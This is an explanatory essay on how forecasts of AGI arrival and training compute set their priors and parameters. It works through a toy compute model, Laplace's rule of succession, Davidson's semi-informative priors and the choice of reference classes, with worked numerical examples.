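# Setting priors and calibrating parameters in forecasts of AI timelines and training compute

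## What does an AI timeline or compute forecast have to assume?

An AI timeline forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually as a probability for each future year. A compute forecast projects how much computation developers will use to train AI systems, and many of the more detailed timelines use one as an input. Governments, investors and AI laboratories plan with both, but published timelines can differ by decades. Part of the difference comes from real disagreement about AI, and a good deal of it comes from numbers that forecasters had to choose at the start. They had to choose them because no system has yet reached the level in question and the record of past systems is short.

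### The target and the units

Forecasts usually target artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of it differ. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires only roughly median human ability across cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

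The choice of target can shift a forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take at face value, since a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Some respondents may have been thinking of how long employers would take to adopt such machines, and some may have reacted to the wording. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reports in its timeline model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), that answers to the same survey also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

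A forecast also needs a unit for compute. Forecasters measure training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train an AI model. This count leaves out algorithmic progress, which lets researchers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute includes that progress by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the raw compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain from algorithms to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

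That 25-fold gain came from image-recognition networks and may not apply to a model that writes code. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure of performance, which makes it harder to determine than a count of operations. Forecasters use it anyway because it combines hardware, spending and algorithmic progress into one number they can project. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as its core input for this reason.

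Another measure, the time horizon, is based on what AI systems can do rather than the inputs used to build them. The testing organisation METR introduced it in 2025. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

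### Starting probabilities

A prior is a forecaster's probability distribution before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the distribution afterward. The same distribution can be a posterior relative to one piece of evidence and a prior relative to another. Davidson calls the output of his method a prior because readers can still update it on what they know about current AI, but he adds that it is technically also a posterior, since it already accounts for the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

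A prior has to come from something other than the evidence at hand. One source is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Davidson's candidate classes include ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Forecasting from such cases is called the outside view. The inside view uses details of the case itself, such as what AI systems consist of, how quickly their inputs grow, and what they still cannot do.

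A 2023 review by the research organisation Epoch AI found that the inside-view timeline models gave earlier dates than the outside-view ones. The median was 2052 for Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which uses the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute AGI needs, and later than 2100 for Davidson's outside-view model. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to the long tails of the outside-view models, which assign a lot of probability to AGI arriving several centuries from now.

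### A toy model

A small model shows how the pieces fit together. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose that AGI needs a training run of 10³⁰ effective FLOP, counted with today's algorithms as the base, and that the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶. Better hardware and bigger budgets together multiply the compute of the largest run by 5 each year. Better algorithms multiply its value by another 3. The requirement is then 2,000 times today's largest run, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It is easier to work in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten, because multiplication turns into addition:

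years to arrival = log₁₀(requirement ÷ largest run) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth) = 3.3 ÷ 1.18 = 2.8

The model's parameters are the requirement, the starting point and the two growth rates, which someone must estimate or assume before the formula yields a date. There are published estimates for the growth rates. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts the growth of effective training compute at over 10-fold a year. At exactly 10-fold, the toy model's wait becomes 3.3 years. Genewein and colleagues also mention an estimate of 6 a year for algorithms, and using it instead of 3 would shorten the wait to 2.4 years.

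None of these changes matters much, but larger ones do. The table gives the wait in years when the requirement rises or falls by a factor of 100 and when growth halves.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Growth of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year | Growth of 0.59 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10³⁰ | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 10³² | 4.5 | 9.0 |

(Halving growth here means halving the orders of magnitude gained each year. That takes the yearly multiplier from 15 to about 3.9, not to 7.5.)

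With exponential growth of a factor of ten every 0.85 years, a requirement 100 times higher adds 1.7 years. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait, whatever its length, which in this case adds 2.8 years. So halving the growth rate adds more delay than a hundredfold higher requirement whenever the remaining gap is more than two orders of magnitude.

The requirement is at least as big a worry, because forecasters' uncertainty about it spans far more than a factor of 100. According to Epoch AI's summary, the estimates that go into biological anchors range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. Those 28 orders of magnitude would take 24 years to cover even if the toy model's pace held throughout.

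The assumed growth rates also matter. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same components as the toy model, namely investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's figures for investment and algorithmic progress with those of participants in a forecasting tournament, which moved the forecast date two to three decades later. The altered model still implied transformative AI by 2070, but the same participants gave that outcome less than 20% when asked directly, so their doubts evidently went beyond the inputs.

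The toy model's other assumptions are open to doubt, as are its inputs. It assumes that AGI arrives once a training run passes a threshold, that growth stays constant until then, and that better algorithms can make up for any amount of missing hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns against the last assumption because compute and algorithms complement each other, so nobody can safely extrapolate performance over many orders of magnitude from gains in only one of them.

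### From one date to a distribution

Nobody knows the parameters exactly, so a forecast of a single date would be too precise. The standard way to account for this uncertainty is Monte Carlo sampling. The forecaster gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce the forecast, which is a distribution of dates.

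In the toy model, the requirement could follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 10³⁰ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the draws fall between 10²⁸ and 10³². A coin toss could decide between the fast and slow growth rates. A draw that pairs a requirement of 2.5 × 10³¹ with slow growth gives 8.0 years, while one that pairs 8 × 10²⁸ with fast growth gives 1.9 years.

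In about 5% of the draws, the requirement is below 5 × 10²⁶, which implies that AGI should already exist. Because it doesn't, the forecaster discards those draws. This is a small Bayesian update, with the full set of draws as the prior and the remaining draws as the posterior, and it raises the median wait from 3.7 years to 3.9. In 80% of the remaining draws, AGI arrives in 1.3 to 8.6 years, with 10% earlier and 10% later. The original calculation's 2.8 years is well towards the early end of that range because half of the draws now use slower growth.

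The output looks more scientific than a guess, but it contains no new information about AI. The standard deviation of two orders of magnitude was invented, and a standard deviation of one would have given a narrower range. The result also depends on whether the parameters are correlated. If a high requirement tended to go with slow growth, the combination that gives nine years in the table would occur more often than the independent draws suggest. Epoch AI similarly criticizes a model of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, for drawing the arrival dates of its component technologies independently, although faster brain scanning would probably speed up neuroscience too. The AI Futures Project builds some correlations into its simulations.

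Sampling a model's parameters does not account for errors in its structure. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, ran the group's model with his own parameters and got a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He then moved his personal median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations and for shortages of training data, which the model does not include.

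### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Writers on forecasting use "calibrate" for two different activities. One is fitting a model, which means choosing parameter values so that the model reproduces observed data. For example, if the compute used in the largest training run grew 25-fold over two years, a modeller would set growth at 5-fold per year.

Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often things happen. For example, events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and about 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% ranges. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

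A model can pass the first test and still fail the second. Years of compute records could fix the toy model's growth rate to two decimal places without showing what the requirement is, because no run has reached it yet. Any requirement above today's largest run fits the history equally well, so the range of 1.3 to 8.6 years could be far too narrow even if the model fits the data perfectly. A good record on other questions is only partly reassuring. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test score by next year, and poorly calibrated on the date of AGI.

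### Why the data are thin

AGI in Davidson's sense does not exist, so no forecast of its arrival can have succeeded yet, though some have already failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from those of predictions that had already failed. Even the arrival of AGI would provide only one date to test forecasts against, and a single date is compatible with almost any wide distribution.

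So forecasters turn to things they can observe more often, such as the compute or test scores of each new leading model. Leading models are also few, since only a handful of companies make them and each releases only a few a year. Sarma and colleagues recount that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. Because these releases came so close together, they give a fair picture of what AI could do at the end of 2025 but almost no information about how much it improves in a year.

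The leading laboratories' models are not independent observations either, because they are built in broadly the same way. Each laboratory pretrains a large model on a great deal of data, trains it further for particular uses, and lets it use extra computation when it answers. If this method has a limit, all the laboratories will reach it at around the same time. By a rough statistical formula, the average of n observations that share a correlation ρ (0 for none, 1 for complete) is only as informative as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, ten models would count as 1.8 independent observations, and a thousand would count as slightly less than two.

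Forecasts can also influence the data that later seem to confirm them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry based its planning on Moore's law, and companies then worked to keep up with that pace.

### Three families of method

Requirement-and-growth models, such as the toy model, estimate how much effective compute AGI needs and project when a training run will reach it. Extrapolated capability trends take a measure of what AI systems can do, such as METR's time horizon, and extend its past growth to a level that the forecaster equates with AGI. The AI Futures Project combines these two approaches by using the time-horizon trend to set its compute requirement. Priors on arrival don't model how AI works; they estimate the chance of success in the coming years from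 how long people have tried without success. Davidson does this with a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that the next attempt succeeds after a run of failures.

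## What follows from AGI not having been built yet?

Most accounts date the field of AI from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. If 2026 ends without AGI, the field will have failed to build it for 70 years. Those failures should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the following year, but how much depends on what the forecaster believed before taking any of them into account.

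### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in a row would not justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun rose on 100% of the observed days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, and started with a uniform prior, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

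Davidson applied this to AGI by treating each calendar year as a trial, so that p is the chance that a year of research produces AGI. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity, which shrinks the weight on high values of p much more than the weight on low ones. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under the new weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

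∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

If s of the n trials have succeeded, the same calculation gives (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Simple counting would give the same result if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the trials began. Statisticians call these extra outcomes virtual observations, and the virtual success keeps the estimate above zero when no trial has succeeded yet.

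By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. Each further failure lowers the next year's chance. The chance of 16 more failures, up to the end of 2036, is therefore 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 65/81, or 0.80, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Why the rule starts too high

With no trials yet, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first. Someone at the Dartmouth conference who used it would have put the chance of AGI within a year at 50%, and within ten years at 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that people in 1956 could have known this. The excess optimism also carries over into later forecasts, because the rule lowers the probability only in response to observed failures.

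Other priors meant to express ignorance don't solve the problem. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform one, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1 and is equivalent to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. Like the uniform prior, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, and it gives an 82% chance within the first ten years.

Davidson's other objection is that the answer depends on the length of a trial. Nothing about AI research makes a year the right length. With two-year trials, Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years, and with one-month trials, 99%.

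The choice of trial length matters less for a forecast made today. After 64 years of failure, yearly trials give a 19.8% chance by 2036, two-year trials give 19.5%, and monthly trials give 20.0%. The figures are close because the real failures by then far outnumber the virtual ones. The choice seriously distorts the forecast only when the record of failures is short. The effect of starting at 50% fades more slowly, as the figures for 2026 below show.

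### A rule without a unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the unit problem with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because their priors differ. Before seeing any data, the first would have given a decade a 1/2 chance of being quiet, and the second only 1/11.

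Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a rate, λ, the average number of events per unit of time. They assume a Poisson process, in which the chance of an event in a short moment is always the same, so the chance of no event in a period T is e^(−λT). A forecaster who knows nothing about λ should have the same prior whether time is measured in months or years. Suppose a change of unit turns λ into λ′, where λ = cλ′. Converting the prior density f to the new unit gives c·f(cλ′), which must equal f(λ′) for every c. Setting λ′ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1) ÷ c, so the prior must be proportional to 1/λ.

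This prior gives every order of magnitude the same weight. A rate between one event per thousand years and one per hundred is as likely as a rate between one per hundred and one per ten. But there are infinitely many orders of magnitude in both directions, so the weights add up to infinity and the prior is not a true probability distribution.

Observed events can fix this. After S events in a period T, the posterior is proportional to λ^(S−1)e^(−λT), and the chance of no event in a further period t is (1 + t/T)^(−S). With no events the fix fails. A long quiet period counts against high rates but not against extremely low ones, and the prior puts infinite weight on those. The formula then gives (1 + t/T)⁰ = 1, which would mean that the event is certain never to happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which gives

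chance of no event in the next t years = 1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

They also reach the same formula by applying Laplace's rule with shorter and shorter trials and, separately, by using a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours explanations a short computer program can express.

These derivations support the formula less than they seem to, because requiring that units not matter doesn't settle how many virtual successes to add. With v virtual successes, the chance of no event is (1 + t/T)^(−v), which doesn't depend on the units whatever the value of v. Shrinking the trials in Laplace's rule gives v = 1 because Laplace's rule already contains one virtual success. The same procedure applied to the Jeffreys prior gives v = ½, which would cut the chance of AGI by 2036, after 70 failed years, from 12.5% to 6.5%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes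 low rates artificially unlikely, and warn against using the rule when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The choice of prior matters less when there are more past events to learn from, and there are none for AGI. For an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030, Sevilla and Erdil's method gives 62% based on the last three such earthquakes, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Based on the last fourteen, their method gives 56%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%.

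The formula also agrees with one that Gott (1993), an astrophysicist, derived without any prior over rates. Gott assumed that the present moment is not special, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the beginning and the end of whatever is being observed. Something that has lasted T years will last more than t years longer only if the fraction of its life already over is less than T ÷ (T + t), which has probability T ÷ (T + t), or 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a sceptical blog post, gives the general version, in which the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past with probability 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Anything therefore has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

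*Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) argues that Gott's reasoning is flawed, but that one of his conclusions is plausible and mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule. The agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation, and Gott's conclusion has the same weakness as Laplace's rule when there is other information. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which by this logic has an even chance of coming down within another month, although most buildings last far longer. For AGI, the assumption that the question is asked at a random moment is also doubtful, because people are more likely to ask when AGI will arrive if AI seems to be advancing quickly.

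### Starting below 50%

Davidson's own repair is to change the starting probability. He replaces the uniform prior with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(v−1)(1 − p)^(w−1). Here v and w act as the numbers of virtual successes and virtual failures. The average of p is v ÷ (v + w), which is the first-trial probability, written 1/N. Each real failure adds one to w, so after n failures the average is v ÷ (v + w + n). Since v + w equals vN, this simplifies to

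chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior is the case where N = 2 and v = ½. Davidson's central choice is v = 1 and N = 300, and he bases the value of N on analogues such as past research efforts.

The same assumptions also give a distribution over the year of arrival. If p were a known number, the count of trials up to the first success would follow a geometric distribution, in which each trial has the same chance of success once all earlier ones have failed. Because p is uncertain, the forecaster averages geometric distributions over the beta distribution, and the result is called a beta-geometric distribution. When v = 1, the chance that the first n trials all fail is

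(N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + n)

The probability that AGI has not been built falls to one half after N − 1 trials, so if N = 300, the median is 299 years after 1956. The distribution has a long tail because p, the chance of success per trial, might be very small. A third of the probability lies beyond 600 years of effort, and 3% lies beyond 10,000.

Davidson's rule avoids the unit problem as long as the forecaster chooses N to match a probability over a fixed period. Suppose the forecaster assigns a 10% chance to AGI in the first 20 years of research. With v = 1, that requires N = 181 for yearly trials and N = 2,161 for monthly ones, and both choices give a 5.3% chance of AGI in the first ten years.

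The table compares the three rules for a forecaster at the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, looking ahead ten years to the end of 2036.

| Rule | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 1/72, or 1.4% | 1 − 71/81, or 12.3% |
| Time-invariant rule | 1/71, or 1.4% | 1 − 70/80, or 12.5% |
| Davidson's rule, N = 300, v = 1 | 1/370, or 0.27% | 1 − 369/379, or 2.6% |

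Removing the unit of time changes Laplace's answer by only 0.2 percentage points. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/300 cuts it by almost a factor of five, even after 70 years of evidence. (Davidson's overall estimates are higher than his calendar-year rule suggests, partly because he also counts trials in researchers' work and in compute.)

At the end of 2020, Davidson's rule with the same inputs gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance has since dropped to 2.6%, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. Six more years without AGI only lowered the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370.

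### How much seventy failures should count

Davidson explains the small update with the example of a traveller who sees no rain in the first ten days in an unfamiliar country. With v = 1, a traveller who initially gave each day a 1/2 chance of rain would lower that to 1/12. One who started at 1/50 would only lower it to 1/60, because that traveller roughly expected ten dry days.

If the yearly chance of building AGI were 1/300, the probability of 70 straight years without it would be 79%. If the yearly chance were 1/1000, that probability would be 93%. These probabilities are close, so 70 years without AGI do little to distinguish the two rates. They are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 1/10, which would produce 70 straight failures less than once in a thousand times.

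The failures therefore greatly reduce optimistic initial estimates but barely change pessimistic ones. With v = 1, a forecaster who started at N = 2 would have given AGI a 91% chance in the first ten years, and one who started at N = 10 would have given it 53%. After 70 failures, their estimates for the next ten years are 12.3% and 11.2%. No value of N can raise the estimate above 12.5%, but a large enough N can make it arbitrarily low. Davidson therefore rejects the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long without success. Someone who gives it a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought it extremely difficult from the start.

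The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less failed trials move them from the first-trial probability. The first two rows of the table below come from Davidson, and the last applies his formula to his central value of N at the end of 2026. Each entry is the chance of success on the next trial.

| Start and record | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
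| 1/100, after 50 failures | 1/600 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/125 | 1/105 |
| 1/100, after 100 failures | 1/1100 | 1/300 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/110 |
| 1/300, after 70 failures | 1/1000 | 1/440 | 1/370 | 1/335 | 1/307 |

Davidson finds the updates in the v = 0.1 column much too large. A forecaster who gave each year a 1/100 chance shouldn't be very surprised by 50 failures, yet the estimate falls by a factor of six. That would make sense for someone who knew that AGI had to be either very easy or very hard. He finds the updates too small with v = 10, since 100 failures had only a 37% chance and should lower the estimate below 1/110. Only many close precedents would justify a prior that firm. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1, which he admits he chose by intuition. Sevilla and Erdil, who otherwise think well of his approach, would like a more rigorous treatment of this choice.

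The choice of v matters less when N is large. In Davidson's forecasts from the end of 2020, raising v from 0.1 to 10 increased the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.0% to 14% when N was 100, but only from 0.93% to 1.6% when N was 1,000.

### Are the years equal trials?

All three rules assume that the chance of success never changes. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's method, calls this assumption "somewhat dubious". Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, and many more people work on AI now than then.

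In these models p stays fixed and only the forecaster's estimate of it falls, so the falling estimate does not mean that AGI gets harder each year. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the general pattern, in which things that have lasted longer tend to have longer futures, can arise even when the chance of ending is constant or rising, provided that the size of that chance is uncertain. The estimate can therefore fall even if research gets closer to success every year.

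The forecast does change, though, if the yearly chance of AGI rises over time. Suppose it grows in proportion to the time since 1956, and the chance of AGI in the first hundred years is still the 25% that N = 300 implies. With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI after τ years is then 30,000 ÷ (30,000 + τ²). After 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next ten is 4.1%, compared with 2.6% when the yearly chance is constant.

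Davidson's first reply to the objection is to start the count later. Someone who thinks success was impossible in the first ten years can start in 1966, which raises the 2.6% only to 2.7%. He concedes that the chance wouldn't have jumped from zero in a single year.

He also tests models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which researchers can complete in any order in one version and must complete one after another in the other. In both versions, the yearly chance of success starts very low, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. He again holds the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. The yearly chance comes within a factor of two of the simple rule's after about 35 years in the any-order version and about 50 years in the sequential one. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, rises from 4.2% to 5.4% if two achievements are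 required, and to 6.9% if a hundred are. It rises because the hundred-year total is fixed, so probability taken from the early decades has to go to later ones.

These results depend on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements remain, since after several decades there might be only one left. Davidson also calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 when the number is known. If each achievement starts with a 50% chance in 1956, as in Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI is 20% with one left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. This calculation treats the achievements as unrelated, which he considers an aggressive assumption. Even if researchers had already managed 997 out of 1,000, the last three would look just as hard as if they had managed none.

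Davidson's most general reply, in Appendix 12 of his report, is to drop the trials. A forecaster can choose a beta-geometric distribution directly, as a description of how much effort AGI might take, without believing that research consists of independent attempts. Davidson argues that using another reasonable distribution would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, his distribution gives 4.2%, compared with 5.2% from a geometric distribution and 5.3% from one that assigns every year the same probability. At 1/100 the gap is wider, with 8.9% compared with 15% and 16%.

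He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. It relies on keeping the forecaster's other views fixed, and the hundred-year total is itself a judgment. Someone who started from a low chance of AGI within 500 years, and assumed many separate achievements, could get a lower forecast than the simple rule gives. The beta-geometric family also can't represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after.

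It works poorly with deadlines for the same reason. If the forecaster is 90% sure of success within twenty trials and sets v = 1, more than half of the probability falls on the first three trials. Davidson recommends other distributions when there is a point by which AGI should almost certainly exist.

### What the count leaves out

Davidson designed the calculation that gives 2.6% to ignore any progress AI researchers have made since 1956. He imagines someone who went into isolation that year and has since received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and the news that AGI does not exist yet. The result is what that person could reasonably believe.

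Davidson accepts that the missing evidence can matter a lot. In 2021 he thought his near-term probabilities were too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. As a simple correction, he suggested that readers who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should count those years as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Expert surveys at the time, however, gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his method did, and he advised readers who trusted them to raise their estimates.

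By his account, a method like this is of little use when people can measure how close they are to a goal and how fast they are approaching it. For example, nobody would forecast the number of transistors on a chip by counting the years in which it had failed to reach some target. People disagree about whether AI has a comparable measure, and a forecaster who trusts such a measure has less reason to rely on the count of failed years.

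The rules are also insensitive to exactly what hasn't been built. Researchers have gone 70 years without building either AGI or superintelligent AI, so Laplace's rule gives both a 12.3% chance by 2036, even though superintelligent AI must be at least as hard to build. Davidson's version allows a larger N for a harder target, but he doubts that the judgments used to set N are precise enough to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI.

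## Which past cases can stand in for AGI?

The rules for counting failed years don't set the first-trial probability, 1/N. Forecasters have to choose it themselves, and the result depends on it more than on any other input. As of the end of 2020, Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 is 0.5% if N is 3,000 and 12% if N is 50. The history of AI includes no successful attempt at AGI from which to estimate N, so forecasters have to decide which other cases are similar enough to use.

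### From a class to a number

Davidson's method has three steps. The forecaster lists several reference classes that AGI might belong to, works out what first-trial probability each one suggests, and weights the results by how relevant each class seems. Projects that succeeded in their first year are too rare to give a base rate directly, as Epoch AI points out, so the second step usually starts from a longer period. If a class suggests a chance P of success within the first T years, then with one virtual success

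N = 1 + T × (1 − P) ÷ P

Davidson illustrates the steps with made-up figures. If researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, N is 1 + 20 × 3, or 61. If scientific fields have a better than 5% chance of reaching their ambitious goals within 50 years, N must be below 951. If technologies that automate as much work as AGI would arrive less than once a century, the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1/100. Someone who thinks of AGI as a large collection of hard problems rather than one might give the 1/61 estimate little weight and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

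### Davidson's four classes

Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build. AGI fits because well-funded organisations are working on it and most relevant experts think it is possible in principle. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would mean N = 76, but he uses three rounder values of 1/N instead. The optimistic value, 1/50, implies a 50% chance of success within 50 years, and the conservative value, 1/300, implies a 25% chance within 100 years. The third, 1/3000, is a lower limit, because he thinks it unreasonable to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century.

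Another class consists of potentially transformative technologies that STEM fields were trying to build in 2020. Davidson uses this class to set an upper limit. He supposes that there are ten such technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, so a prior that predicts more is too high. This gives a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 if he expects fewer than 0.25.

Technologies that have transformed work and society are very rare, and Davidson assumes there have been two. Spread evenly over 10,000 years, two events would mean a yearly chance of 1/5000. But he assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to the technological progress made that year, which makes it much higher in modern times, and he arrives at a yearly chance of 1/130. This is an upper limit on the chance of AGI, because AGI is only one of the transformative technologies that might come next. People sometimes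 object that AGI's effects would be too large to be realistic, and this class can be used to quantify that objection. However, the class may have no real members if nothing so far has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

The last class is mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures stay open, without explicitly selecting them for difficulty. Davidson reports its estimate that mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of resolving an open conjecture in the next year of research. At that rate, half of all conjectures would take longer than 118 years to resolve.

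The table shows the probability of AGI by 2036 that each figure implies, as of the end of 2020, with one virtual success and counting from 1956. The percentages for 1/130 and 1/170 come from applying Davidson's formula to his figures.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that STEM fields set out to build | above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
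| Technologies that STEM fields were attempting in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four reference classes, but proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. The class that most resembles AGI has 11 examples, which Davidson picked by hand.

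Davidson favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leaning towards the higher end, with 1/300 as his central value. He doesn't use a formula to combine the figures. His range differs from the one where the constraints overlap, which is 1/3000 to 1/130, or 1/3000 to 1/300 with the stricter limit from technologies under way in 2020. He treats all the constraints as suggestive and considers all the arguments fairly weak. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction, and a factor of three on either side of 1/300 covers nearly his whole range.

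Davidson has one more reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster starts out 20% sure that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 for the case where it is possible, the failures up to 2020 raise that 20% to 29%. With 1/10, they raise it to 67%, which he finds implausibly large. He takes this as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak reason to stay below 1/100.

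### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, which can give different estimates. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) traces this problem to the logician John Venn, who in 1888 discussed a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. To estimate how much longer the man will live, one could use the records of all humans, all men, Englishmen aged fifty or over, or people with consumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called such sets "reference classes".

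Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because a narrower class contains more similar cases but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only the Englishman himself. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed forecasting from reference classes to correct overoptimistic predictions. According to Theising, their only instruction for building a class was to use similar cases. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later wrote that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

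The candidates for AGI are even more varied. Davidson's reviewers suggested hard business problems, the growth of the world economy, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. They also suggested measuring how long technologies take to go from conception to reality. That took about a century for computers, counting from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and more than two thousand years for flight, counting from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would give.

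Forecasters can pick whichever reference class supports what they already believe. Someone who expects AGI soon can point to the successes of physics and medicine, a sceptic can point to alchemy, and neither comparison is absurd. Even within the class that Davidson considers most relevant, his lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 60. Epoch AI warns that the choice of classes makes "a really big difference" to his conclusions.

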